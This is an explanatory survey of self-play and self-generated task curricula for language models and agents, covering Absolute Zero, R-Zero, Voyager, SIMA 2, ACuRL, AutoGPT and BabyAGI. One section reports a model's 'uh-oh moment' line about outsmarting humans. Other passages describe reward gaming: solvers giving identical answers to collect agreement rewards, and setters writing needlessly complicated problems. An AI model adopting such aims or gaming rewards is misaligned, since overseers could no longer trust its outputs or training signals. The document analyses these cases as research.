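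In a corridor of 25 positions, a setter that moved at random helped the solver at first but later held it back, because random steps rarely lead far from the start. A trained setter chose longer trips as the solver improved. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also show that, in a simple world with a finite number of states and no randomness, if neither player can do better by changing its own policy, the solver must know the fastest route between any two states. Otherwise the setter could earn a reward by taking the fastest route between two states where the solver is slow. The argument does not show that training will reach this point.

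In the maze, an agent that also played this game learned to reach a flag in far fewer attempts than one that trained only on finding the flag. This count excludes the self-play episodes, since they use no outside reward.

### The same game with a robot arm

*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) later used the game as the only source of training goals for a simulated robot arm. The setter moved objects around a table for a fixed number of steps, and their final arrangement became the solver's goal. The setter earned 1 point for any valid goal and 5 more if the solver failed, but lost 3 for leaving objects outside the working area. The solver earned points for each object within a small distance and angle of its target.

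Random target positions would almost never include a block held in the air, but a setter with a gripper can create that goal by picking up a block. Its recorded movements also show how to reach the goal. Whenever the solver failed, it trained to imitate those movements, with the final arrangement as the goal. The team left out the setter's movements for goals the solver had reached, because the setter sometimes arrived at an arrangement by accident and took a clumsy route. They also matched each player against older versions of its opponent in a fifth of the games, so that the player would not forget how to deal with them.

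The resulting policy could perform hand-designed tasks that the researchers had kept out of training, including setting a table, stacking blocks and solving simple puzzles. All of this took place in simulation.

### Absolute Zero: one model, three kinds of task

A language model can easily write a question that has no answer. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoid this by having the model write programs and letting a Python interpreter run them. Each task comes from a program, an input and the output that the program returns for it. Suppose the program sorts a list and returns the second item, and the input is [5, 2, 9]. The interpreter returns 5. Hiding different parts gives three kinds of task:

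| Kind of task | What the solver sees | What the solver has to find | How the interpreter checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [5, 2, 9] | The output | Compares the answer with 5 |
| Abduction | The program and 5 | An input that gives this output | Runs the program on the answer, so [1, 5] also counts |
| Induction | Several inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program that fits them | Runs the new program, including on examples the solver has not seen |

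Every valid task has at least one solution, as in the game with Alice and Bob. The interpreter has already computed the output for a deduction task, the setter's own input solves an abduction task, and an existing program solves an induction task.

A single language model plays both roles, with different prompts. One round of training has four steps.

1. **Propose.** The model reads some of its earlier tasks and writes a new one that should differ from them. For induction, it receives a stored program and writes new inputs and a description.
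2. **Validate.** The interpreter runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice.
3. **Solve.** The model attempts the valid tasks, and the interpreter checks its answers.
4. **Update.** Reinforcement learning adjusts the model using its rewards in both roles.

The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

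As a solver, the model earns 1 for a correct answer. As a setter, it earns a reward that depends on the share of attempts $\bar r$ that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the model attempts a task eight times, the task setter's reward is 0.875 when one attempt succeeds, 0.5 when four succeed, and zero when all or none succeed. Badly formatted or invalid responses incur a penalty.

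Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reward for moderate difficulty, although the highest payment goes to tasks that the model almost always fails. Averaging over luck explains much of the difference. If the true chance of solving a task is $p$ and the model makes $n$ attempts, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{propose}}] = (1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

The second term is the probability that every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the expected reward peaks at about 0.65 for tasks the model solves 26% of the time. A task with a 1% chance of success has an expected reward of only 0.07, because the model usually fails all eight attempts.

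The paper presents this reward as an estimate of how much the model would improve by practising a task. But the reward measures only current difficulty, so, like other difficulty rules, it can favour tasks that depend on chance, such as predicting a coin toss. Running each program twice filters out many of these tasks, though it can miss a program whose output changes only rarely.

### What the model gained

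Zhao and colleagues trained several small models and tested them on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average.

| Starting model | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
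| Qwen2.5 (general), 7 billion | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

Among the coding models, the gains grew with size. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the smallest model levelled off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps. Llama gained more from an existing method that uses mathematics problems selected by people, which raised its score to 20.5.

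The 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 1.8 points higher overall than the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Most of its gain came in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though it had practised only on code. Some models trained directly on mathematics problems averaged higher in that subject, up to 45.8. The "zero" in the name means that this stage of training used no human-selected problems, but the starting models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code, and the researchers chose the three kinds of task and the reward.

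To find out which parts mattered, the team removed them one at a time from the system that trained the general 7-billion model:

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 46.8 |
| Model trained as a solver only | 45.4 |
| Setter sees no earlier tasks | 43.8 |
| No induction tasks | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 |
| Before training | 39.8 |

Of the 7.0 points gained, only 1.4 came from training the model to set better tasks. The other 5.6 came from solving tasks that the model proposed when prompted, without that training. Showing the model earlier tasks made more difference than rewarding it for the tasks it set, possibly because it led to more varied proposals. Most of the benefit in this experiment came from having a large supply of valid, varied tasks.

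### The "uh-oh moment"

During training, the Llama model occasionally wrote disturbing passages in its reasoning. In the example that Zhao and colleagues flagged as an "uh-oh moment", it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

The passage is weak evidence that the model had such an aim. Language models can reproduce the tone of stories and arguments in their training text, and this model was rewarded for setting and solving programming tasks, not for outsmarting people. Establishing that self-play caused the passage would require comparing how often the model writes such text on the same prompts before and after training.

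The example does reveal a gap in the training. The interpreter checks programs and answers, and the format check covers the layout of a response. Neither penalizes a passage like this if the answer that follows is correct. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee a system that chooses its own tasks.

### R-Zero replaces the interpreter with a vote

Most questions can't be checked by running a program, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the solver's own answers as the check. It starts with two copies of the same language model, a setter (the "Challenger") and a solver, and trains them in turns. The setter writes a mathematics question, and the solver answers it ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct.

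If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match this label, the setter's main reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

It is highest when half the answers agree. Absolute Zero's reward looks quite different for the same number of attempts:

| Matching answers out of eight | Absolute Zero (matches the interpreter) | R-Zero (matches the most common answer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
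| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The setter loses some of its reward if its question closely resembles others in the batch. After its turn, the setter writes 8,000 questions, and the program keeps those for which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The solver then trains on these questions and earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label.

After three rounds, the average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.2 to 54.7 for one with 8 billion. Training the setter seems to have mattered more in R-Zero than in Absolute Zero. According to the project page for *R-Zero*, the smaller model scored 44.4 after practising on questions from an untrained setter, and 48.1 after the first round with a trained one. Huang and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero on their four models, and R-Zero scored 1 to 3.5 points higher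 in mathematics, though it had practised on mathematics while Absolute Zero had practised on code.

### Labels that get worse as questions get harder

The majority answer can be wrong. If the correct answer to a question is 12 and six of the ten attempts give 14, the solver earns its reward for answering 14, and training then makes the mistake more common.

To measure how often this happens, Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and compared the labels with answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model.

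| Round | Labels that agree with GPT-4o | Accuracy of the first-round solver | Mathematics score after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 59% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 53% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 47% | 49.1 |

The same solver did worse on each new set of questions, so the questions were getting harder, as intended, but their labels also became less reliable. The exact figures depend on GPT-4o, whose answers the team treated as always correct.

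In a fourth round, the 4-billion-parameter model's score dropped to 46.5. The 1.7-billion model had peaked after two rounds and the 0.6-billion model after one. All three remained better than before training, but a larger size delayed the decline without preventing it. Inaccurate labels are a plausible cause, although the 4-billion model kept improving while its label accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. The team did not report label accuracy for the fourth round.

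A falling score on training questions is less worrying. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, the solver's reward drops sharply with each new batch from the setter because the new questions are harder.

Huang told VentureBeat that long-term improvement without a plateau remains "a significant hurdle". For tasks without a single right answer, he suggested training a third model to judge quality, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the setter and solver. For now, R-Zero may be more useful as preparation for ordinary training. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 2.35 points higher when it went through R-Zero before training on problems with human-supplied answers than when it trained on those problems alone.

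### Why self-play collapses

Researchers have since extended this kind of training to games and agents, as *LongZero* (2026) notes, and have also investigated why it breaks down. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) distinguish a filter that decides which tasks enter training from a reward that depends on the correct answer, two safeguards that are easy to confuse.

They used a version of Absolute Zero's deduction task, in which the solver predicts a program's output. The filter admitted only programs that ran without errors and gave the same output twice. The solver earned its reward either for matching the interpreter's output or for agreeing with its other attempts at the same task. The team repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language with 15 operators, where every valid expression evaluates to a single whole number. The ranges in this table cover different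 rewards for the setter.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 14% | 53% |
| On | Correct output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Correct output | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

The solver improved with the filter on, even when its reward never used the correct answer. Without the filter, it lost almost all its ability to predict Python outputs, whatever the reward.

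When a solver is rewarded for agreement among its attempts, the easiest strategy is to give the same answer every time. If all 16 attempts answer "0", they all receive the full reward. Within about 200 steps, solvers trained without the filter were earning nearly the maximum reward while getting almost nothing right.

A reward for correct outputs fails for another reason. Without the filter, the setter drifts towards programs with no stable output, such as those whose printed result depends on the order in which Python lists the items in a set. The interpreter's output is then partly arbitrary, so the solver can learn little from trying to match it. This can't happen in the tiny language, where solvers with this reward stayed close to their starting accuracy.

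In the Python runs without the filter, Pu and colleagues compared two setters for a solver rewarded for agreement. One setter's reward used the interpreter's outputs, and the other's used the outputs the setter itself had claimed. Counterintuitively, the solver collapsed faster with the first setter. The team attributes this to the first setter's cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts could more easily agree on an answer, right or wrong.

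When the team let the filter admit 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test scores held. Its accuracy on tests of output prediction collapsed only when the filter admitted 40% of those programs, so a developer who watched only test scores would notice the problem late.

These findings suggest a weakness in R-Zero, which filters questions by how far the answers agree and has no independent check on whether a question is well posed. Pu and colleagues did not test R-Zero, and its decline was much milder than the collapses they produced. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes collapse as the default when either the filter or the reward's link to reality fails. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, since a strict filter was enough on its own to prevent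 collapse.

### Plateaus, and rewards beyond difficulty

A strict filter prevents collapse, but Pu and colleagues found that learning levelled off even in stable runs. They attribute this to the setter's limited ability to come up with new problems.

A setter can also produce problems that are valid and hard but useless. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that, over long runs, setters learn to earn rewards by writing artificially complicated problems that don't help the solver. It addresses this by giving the same language model a third role, the *guide*, which scores each new problem by how natural it is and how relevant it is to target problems the solver has not yet solved.

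The test was in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. With the guide, the system took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the level where the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method was expected to plateau. After 200 rounds and 6.3 million generated responses, a model with 7 billion parameters solved more problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters that had four attempts at each. This is the best evidence here that such training can continue well beyond R-Zero's handful of rounds, but the result depended on target problems that the setter did not choose and a checker that can verify every proof.

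*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) criticises R-Zero's reward on similar grounds. In its setting, a model answers questions about images and can use software tools. Disagreement among the solver's answers shows that a question confuses the solver, but not whether the question needs a tool or would teach the solver to use one better.

*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the setter for the likely effect of practice. For each proposed task, the program computes a *gradient*, the direction in which training on that task would push the solver's parameters. It then computes the gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ for a reference set of problems with known solutions. The reward for task $i$ is the similarity of the two directions:

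$$r_i = \cos(g_i, g_{\text{ref}})$$

A task scores close to 1 if practising it would change the solver in nearly the same way as practising the reference problems, and below 0 if it would change the solver in the opposite direction. Tasks that the solver always or never solves are not eligible. In another version, the reference is the single problem that the setter started from, and the reward shrinks if the new task copies that problem too closely. The setter writes the tasks in both versions, but whoever supplies the reference problems strongly influences which tasks it learns to write.

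## Voyager, a Minecraft agent that writes its own curriculum

Absolute Zero and R-Zero train a language model on tasks that it sets itself. Voyager, a program that plays Minecraft, leaves its model unchanged and learns by saving code that worked. The model is a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023. As Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) explain in *Voyager*, Minecraft suits this kind of experiment because it has no set ending or storyline. Players dig up blocks and turn them into tools, following a progression known as the tech tree. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds.

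### The prompt that asks for the next task

Before each task, Voyager sends GPT-4 a prompt written as a player's request for advice. The player's overall goal is to "discover as many diverse things as possible", complete as many different tasks as possible and become the best Minecraft player in the world. GPT-4 must act as a mentor and name one task in a short, fixed format, such as "Mine [quantity] [block]" or "Craft [quantity] [item]". The task should be new and interesting but not too hard for the player's current skills and resources. GPT-4 should repeat an old task only to collect materials for a harder one.

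The rest of the prompt describes in words what the player is carrying and wearing, the blocks and creatures within 32 blocks, any chests it has seen, its position, health and hunger, the time of day, and the type of landscape. It also lists the tasks Voyager has completed and those it has failed. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, adds background by writing questions about the game, such as how to obtain diamond ore, and answering them.

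GPT-4 reasons about all this and replies with a single task, so one call both generates and selects the goal. Voyager doesn't measure progress, as CURIOUS did for each of the robot arm's modules, so GPT-4 has to judge from the lists of completed and failed tasks what the player is ready to learn.

### From a proposed task to a stored skill

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 had to correct a program for crafting a stone shovel. A full cycle for such a task runs as follows.

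1. **Propose.** The player has mined some stone, and GPT-4 suggests crafting one stone shovel.
2. **Look up old skills.** GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for how to do this. The program compares it with descriptions of the stored skills and retrieves the five closest.
3. **Write code.** GPT-4 reads those skills, the available commands and the player's situation, then writes a function in JavaScript, a common programming language.
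4. **Run it.** The function fails. The game's log reports that the shovel needs two more sticks, and that the sticks need two more planks.
5. **Judge.** A separate call to GPT-4, with its own prompt, receives the task and the player's new situation. It finds no shovel in the inventory, so it reports a failure and suggests what to do next.
6. **Revise.** GPT-4 gets its old code back with the log and the criticism. It adds steps that check for planks and sticks and collect any that are missing. This time the judge finds a shovel.
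7. **Store.** GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the function, and the program saves both in the skill library.

Voyager gives GPT-4 four attempts at the code for each task. Errors from the JavaScript interpreter go into the next prompt. When GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", for example, the program crashed because Minecraft has no such item, and GPT-4 changed the code to craft a wooden axe. If all four attempts fail, Voyager adds the task to the failed list and prompts GPT-4 for another, though GPT-4 may propose the same task again later.

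A stored skill can call others. For example, the function for smelting five pieces of iron calls an older function that crafts a furnace if the player doesn't have one. Because each skill is a separate piece of code, learning a new one doesn't damage the rest, whereas the network in CURIOUS could lose old skills. In a test of 309 lookups, the five skills retrieved included the relevant one 96.5% of the time.

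GPT-4 was prompted to write general functions that check for the items they need, but it didn't always do so. One skill in the library mines exactly ten blocks of one kind of rock, below a certain depth. It tries to equip an iron pickaxe without checking that the player has one.

### What the team decided in advance

In this cycle, GPT-4 proposes every task and writes every skill. Wang and colleagues wrote the overall goal, and several of their other choices also limited the tasks GPT-4 could propose.

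- **Excluded tasks.** GPT-4 must not propose placing, building, planting or trading. The version available to the team accepted only text, so neither the player nor the judge could see whether a wall was straight or a hole had the right shape. The prompt also rules out shelters, even at night, because the player should keep exploring.
- **Warm-up schedule.** At first the prompt mentions only ten basic kinds of item, such as logs and pickaxes, along with the player's equipment, position and nearby blocks. Creatures appear after five completed tasks and the full inventory after seven. The type of landscape follows after ten, and health, hunger, time and the background questions after 15. Early tasks therefore tend to involve basic materials.
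- **Programming interface.** GPT-4 controls the player through ready-made commands for jobs such as mining a block, crafting an item or killing a creature. A software library called Mineflayer handles the walking, aiming and fighting.
- **Survival.** If the player dies, it returns to life nearby and keeps its inventory, so a dangerous task costs it very little.

*VoyagerVision* (2025), a follow-up on what visual information could add, notes that Voyager's curriculum prompt focuses on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond. Voyager cannot see the game, but with human help it also built a house and a portal to another of the game's worlds. In one version, a person looked at the structure and criticised it, and in another, a person split the job into small steps.

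### What Voyager discovered

No existing language-model agent could play Minecraft without changes, so the team adapted three general-purpose ones. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds reflection on past mistakes, and AutoGPT splits a large aim into subgoals. The team told all three to explore the world and get as many items as possible. The table shows three runs of each agent, with a limit of 160 rounds of prompting. The last three columns give the average number of rounds to the first tool of each kind.

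| Agent | Different items found in each run | Wooden tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 63, 58, 67 | 6 | 21 | 102 (one run only) |
| AutoGPT | 11, 22, 25 | 92 | 135 | Never |
| Reflexion | 5, 5, 5 | Never | Never | Never |
| ReAct | 4, 4, 2 | Never | Never | Never |

Voyager found 63 items on average, about 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT. Wang et al. (2024) give the ratio as 3.1 in the journal version. The most quoted result, that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster, is less reliable. It comes from dividing AutoGPT's average of 92 by Voyager's 6, and AutoGPT's runs varied so much (92 ± 72) that a few more runs could change the ratio considerably.

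The comparison with AutoGPT also involves several differences at once. AutoGPT had no skill library and no judge, and it treated a subgoal as complete whenever its code ran without an error. To find out which parts of Voyager mattered, the team replaced or removed them one at a time.

| Change to Voyager | Effect on the number of items found |
|---|---|
| Next task is a random item | 93% fewer |
| GPT-3.5 writes the code | 5.7 times fewer |
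| No judge | 73% fewer |
| No skill library | Discoveries level off later in the run |

The random curriculum drew each task from a list of 101 items that Voyager had obtained in other runs, so it could assign a diamond sword before the player had a wooden pickaxe. The number of distinct items obtained fell by 93%, to about four, which is no better than ReAct. This is strong evidence that the order of tasks matters, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 picks a particularly good order. A simple rule, such as choosing any new item whose ingredients are within reach, would have been a stronger baseline.

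The team also wrote a curriculum by hand, and the agent found fewer items with it than with GPT-4's. But the handwritten curriculum consisted of ten steps leading to a single diamond, so it was a poor plan for collecting a wide variety of items.

Pappalardo and colleagues, who used a language model to choose among goals in Craftax, give a more general reason why order matters. They argue that an agent can safely pick whichever task it would currently improve on most when three conditions hold: all tasks are equally important, practising one doesn't immediately affect performance on the others, and practising one doesn't change how much the agent can learn later. Minecraft breaks the third condition because the player needs each tool to get the next.

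Without the judge, Voyager made four attempts at every task and had no check on which had worked. Its item count fell 73%, to about 17. The experiment removed both of the judge's functions, which were stopping work on finished tasks and suggesting corrections for unfinished ones.

### Tasks that don't exist and successes that go unnoticed

GPT-4 sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as crafting a copper sword or a copper chestplate, neither of which existed in the game at the time. It may have extended a pattern, since Minecraft had swords of wood, stone, iron, gold and diamond. IMAGINE produced the goal "grow red lamp" in much the same way. Voyager gives up on such a task after four attempts and records it as too hard.

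GPT-4 made similar mistakes in its code. It tried to burn cobblestone as fuel, which the game doesn't allow, and it called commands that weren't in the interface. Many of these errors showed up in the interpreter's output or the game's log, so GPT-4 had a chance to correct them.

Nothing in the system checks the judge. Spiders drop string when they die, but the judge sometimes failed to recognise string in the player's inventory as evidence that the player had killed one, so Voyager treated the finished task as unfinished.

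The judge could also mark a failed attempt as a success. An example in its prompt treats rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the player has killed a zombie. The prompt describes the inventory only after the attempt, so flesh left over from an earlier fight would look the same. Wang and colleagues don't report how often either error occurred.

### What GPT-4 already knew about Minecraft

People have written a great deal about Minecraft online, and GPT-4 learned from text of this kind. The team says the curriculum draws on this knowledge. They found the Minecraft wiki optional because GPT-3.5 already understood how the game worked. Some of what looks like discovery is therefore closer to trying out recipes that the model had already learned from text.

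Another of the team's tests gives a rough idea of how much Voyager relied on this knowledge, because GPT-4 could usually complete new tasks without the stored skills, though more slowly. The team put the player in a new world with an empty inventory and asked for four items it had not made before: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. GPT-4 split each task into subgoals. With the skill library, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and needed about 18 to 21 rounds of prompting. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 of 12 and needed about 26 to 36 rounds.

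AutoGPT, which also used GPT-4, failed all 12 attempts. With Voyager's library, it succeeded in four. So knowledge of the game wasn't enough without a good way to test and correct the code.

The experiment with GPT-3.5 doesn't show how much GPT-4's knowledge of the game contributed either. GPT-3.5 only wrote the code, while GPT-4 still chose the tasks and judged the results, so the drop in performance mostly reflects weaker programming. A better test would change the game's recipes or rename its items, so that what GPT-4 had read would no longer apply. Wang and colleagues did not try this, so their results don't show how well such a curriculum would work in an unfamiliar world.

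### SIMA 2 learns a game from the screen

Voyager's scores date from an early period of language-model agents, but later systems have kept its division of labour between a task setter, an agent and a judge. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), from Google DeepMind, applies this division to an agent that plays 3D games as a person would, seeing only the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The agent has no ready-made command for mining a block and no list of nearby objects.

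This is much harder for a language model than writing code. Without special training, the company's Gemini Pro model succeeded only 7% of the time on tasks from the team's training games, and the smaller Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time. To make SIMA 2, the team trained Flash-Lite on many recordings of people playing, with instructions attached, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks.

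To let SIMA 2 improve in a new game, the team added two more Gemini models. The *task setter* uses what is happening in the game to choose an instruction that SIMA 2 can probably carry out from where it is. The *reward model* scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. Completing the task raises the score, unnecessary actions lower it, and 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts, so practice changes its parameters, whereas Voyager's stay fixed. The task setter can also use the scores to assign more practice on weak skills.

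The main test was ASKA, a game about building a Viking village that SIMA 2 had never played. The team chose it partly because it came out only in 2024, so Gemini would have less prior knowledge of it than of Minecraft. They began with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. At first, SIMA 2 passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for several hours or more.

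Those scores warrant some caution because the reward model that produced them also supplied the training signal, so SIMA 2 may have learned some behaviour that the model scores too highly. A second experiment gives better evidence. The task setter, prompted to focus on gathering, crafting, menus and building, chose the practice tasks. Afterwards, people guided the agent through ASKA's tech tree with typed instructions. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

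The agent also practised in photorealistic scenes from Genie 3, a neural network that generates a world in response to the player's actions. After it practised navigation tasks in city scenes, its scores there often rose by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, which it hadn't practised.

SIMA 2 improved in ASKA without human recordings of that game. But people had supplied most of its earlier training data, and the team had adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. The instruction to work on skills that advance the game serves the same purpose as Voyager's standing aim. The SIMA Team still lists difficulty with long, multi-step tasks, difficulty with precise control, and a short memory among the agent's weaknesses.

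### Agents that practise using a computer

An agent that uses office software can also meet a program it has never used. In 2026, Xue, Liao and colleagues described ACuRL in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*. The system trains small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that read screenshots and operate a computer. The models practised on six programs, including a spreadsheet, an email client and an astronomy viewer.

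The agent first clicks around a program freely and looks through documents that the team collected from the web. GPT-5, a much larger model, reads the record of this exploration and writes 256 tasks based on what the agent saw. The agent practises them by reinforcement learning and then attempts each one several times. GPT-5 uses the success rates to write the next set:

- If the agent nearly always succeeds at a task, GPT-5 writes a harder version.
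- If it succeeds some of the time, GPT-5 keeps the main skills and changes the situation.
- If it rarely succeeds, GPT-5 breaks the task into simpler ones.

People who checked 144 of the tasks found that 94% made sense and could be carried out. Grounding matters because a task like "make the title on slide 3 bold" is impossible if the presentation has only two slides.

After three rounds, success on separate test tasks from existing benchmarks had risen by 3 to 29 percentage points in the program where the agent had practised. These are some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter agent, which practised on one program at a time:

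| Program | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Impress (presentations) | 27.0% | 39.2% |
| Writer (documents) | 18.9% | 30.1% |
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 15.3% | 24.2% |
| KAlgebra (mathematics) | 9.7% | 26.9% |
| Celestia (astronomy) | 10.1% | 18.2% |

Practice on one program didn't reduce the agent's average across all six. When it practised on five programs in turn, that average rose from 22.0% to 31.7%. The tests checked results with fixed rules, so these gains don't depend on the model that judged the training attempts.

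Xue and colleagues also had GPT-5 write new tasks in each round without seeing how the agent had done. The 7-billion-parameter agent still improved from 31.1% to 36.4% in Impress, more than half the gain of the full system, which reached 40.7%. This loss is much smaller than Voyager's 93% drop, but the random tasks were of different kinds. ACuRL's still came from a capable model and suited the program, whereas Voyager's could require tools that the player couldn't make yet. When the same agent practised only the first set of tasks for the same total time, it peaked after the first round and ended at 32.6%.

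The training judge, a smaller version of GPT-5, compares the state of the program before and after each attempt. This would catch leftover rotten flesh, which Voyager's judge could mistake for a new success. The training judge also has to cite a screenshot or an action as evidence that the agent has met each requirement. In a sample of 288 attempts, the judge agreed with people 93.7% of the time, and its accuracy did not steadily decline over the three rounds.

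The agent in ACuRL supplies the experience used to create its tasks, but a stronger model, GPT-5, writes them in the main experiments. The method doesn't depend entirely on GPT-5, since the gains were still substantial when the 8-billion-parameter model wrote the tasks. The trained agents remained far below human level. Most of their failures came from gaps in knowledge, poor planning, stopping too early or repeating the same actions.

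## AutoGPT, BabyAGI and agents that prompt themselves

Unlike Voyager, whose overall aim came from its researchers, AutoGPT and BabyAGI take theirs from the user. The two programs appeared within days of each other in spring 2023. In both, a language model works out the steps, and the program feeds the model's output back to it as its next instruction. This self-prompting loop lets the program continue without a person prompting each step.

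### AutoGPT proposes one command at a time

Toran Bruce Richards, who according to Fortune (2023) runs a company in Edinburgh called Significant Gravitas, wrote AutoGPT shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user starts by giving the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The program's own example is "Entrepreneur-GPT", whose role is to run businesses with the sole aim of increasing the user's net worth. *Explain Auto-GPT*, a set of notes on an early version, follows a more modest agent with one goal, to search for news about GPT-4. A round goes like this:

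1. **Run the last command.** The program carries out a Google search and gets a list of articles.
2. **Prompt the model.** GPT-4 receives the result along with the user's goals.
3. **Read the reply.** GPT-4 answers in a fixed format, with its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command. Here it proposes saving the links to a file because its own memory is short. The criticism warns against cluttering the disk with unnecessary files.
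4. **Ask the user.** She can approve the command, approve the next several at once, reply with feedback or quit.

The user never asked for a file. The model added that step and justified it by citing her goal. The criticism comes from the same model in the same reply, so it is a weaker check than Voyager's separate judge.

For longer jobs, the program keeps its memory in a database. Users can switch off the approval step, but the 2023 Auto-GPT instructions advise against this "continuous mode" because the agent may run forever or do things its user would not have authorised. Another option, called self-feedback, has the agent check its actions against its current goals, at extra cost.

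### BabyAGI keeps a list

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, had noticed people asking ChatGPT for business ideas and carrying out its suggestions. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, he recalls wondering whether he could remove the person and build an autonomous startup founder in a weekend. He then gave the program the objective "make the world a better place" and realised that it could take on more than startups. Fortune reports that a friend named it BabyAGI. Nakajima writes in the BabyAGI repository that the name isn't a claim to have built artificial general intelligence.

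The simplified version that he published has 105 lines of code. It makes three calls to a language model in an endless loop:

1. **Execute.** The program takes the first task from a list and asks the model to do it, given the user's objective and some context from earlier tasks. It stores the result in a database.
2. **Create.** The model reads the objective, the task it has just done, the result and the tasks still waiting. It then writes new tasks.
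3. **Reorder.** The model sorts the whole list with the objective in mind.

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, published its own versions. Its *BabyAGI User Guide* has prompts for generating new tasks that don't overlap with the unfinished ones, and the reordering prompt includes the instruction "Do not remove any tasks."

The second call is the goal generator and the third is the goal selector. There is no separate verifier, since the program removes each task from the list as soon as it starts the task and doesn't check it afterward. Unlike CURIOUS, BabyAGI doesn't measure progress, and it doesn't reward novelty. The model adds tasks to the list only for their apparent usefulness to the user's objective.

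### From a short weather report to a month of wind speeds

LangChain's *BabyAGI* page prints a run with the objective "Write a short weather report for SF today". The model had a web search and a tool for writing to-do lists. The first task, making such a list, is built into the program. These are eight of the ten rounds:

| Round | Task | Result | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a to-do list | Sunny, 70°F, light winds, low humidity, and much the same for the next few days | 8 |
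| 2 | Find the temperature forecast for the next few days | 63°, 65°, 71°, 73° and 66° | 12 |
| 3 | Find the wind forecast for the next few days | West winds of 10 to 20 mph | 12 |
| 4 | Research average precipitation in the past week | A garbled forecast of rain and snow | 12 |
| 5 | Research average wind speed in the past month | 3.2 metres per second | 11 |
| 8 | Create a graph of the past week's weather | A description of a graph | 8 |
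| 9 | Create a graph of the forecast | A claim that the graph exists | 6 |
| 10 | Research average wind speed in the past month | 2.7 metres per second | – |

The first reply was more or less the report the user wanted, although the task had been to make a list. But it ended with a remark about the next few days, which the model turned into tasks about forecasts. In the same list, the model added tasks to find averages from the past week. It soon added more, first to compare the forecasts with those averages and then to find averages for the past month. Each task is a reasonable follow-up to something before it, and all of them concern the weather in San Francisco, but none is to write today's report.

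Much of this drift comes from what each call receives. The call that creates tasks receives a list of unfinished tasks but not finished ones, so nothing in its input shows that the wind-speed task is already done. In LangChain's Python version, the call that executes tasks receives the titles of up to five earlier tasks without their results, so the first answer wasn't available to it either. No call checks whether the objective has been met. That version stops only if the user has set a maximum number of rounds.

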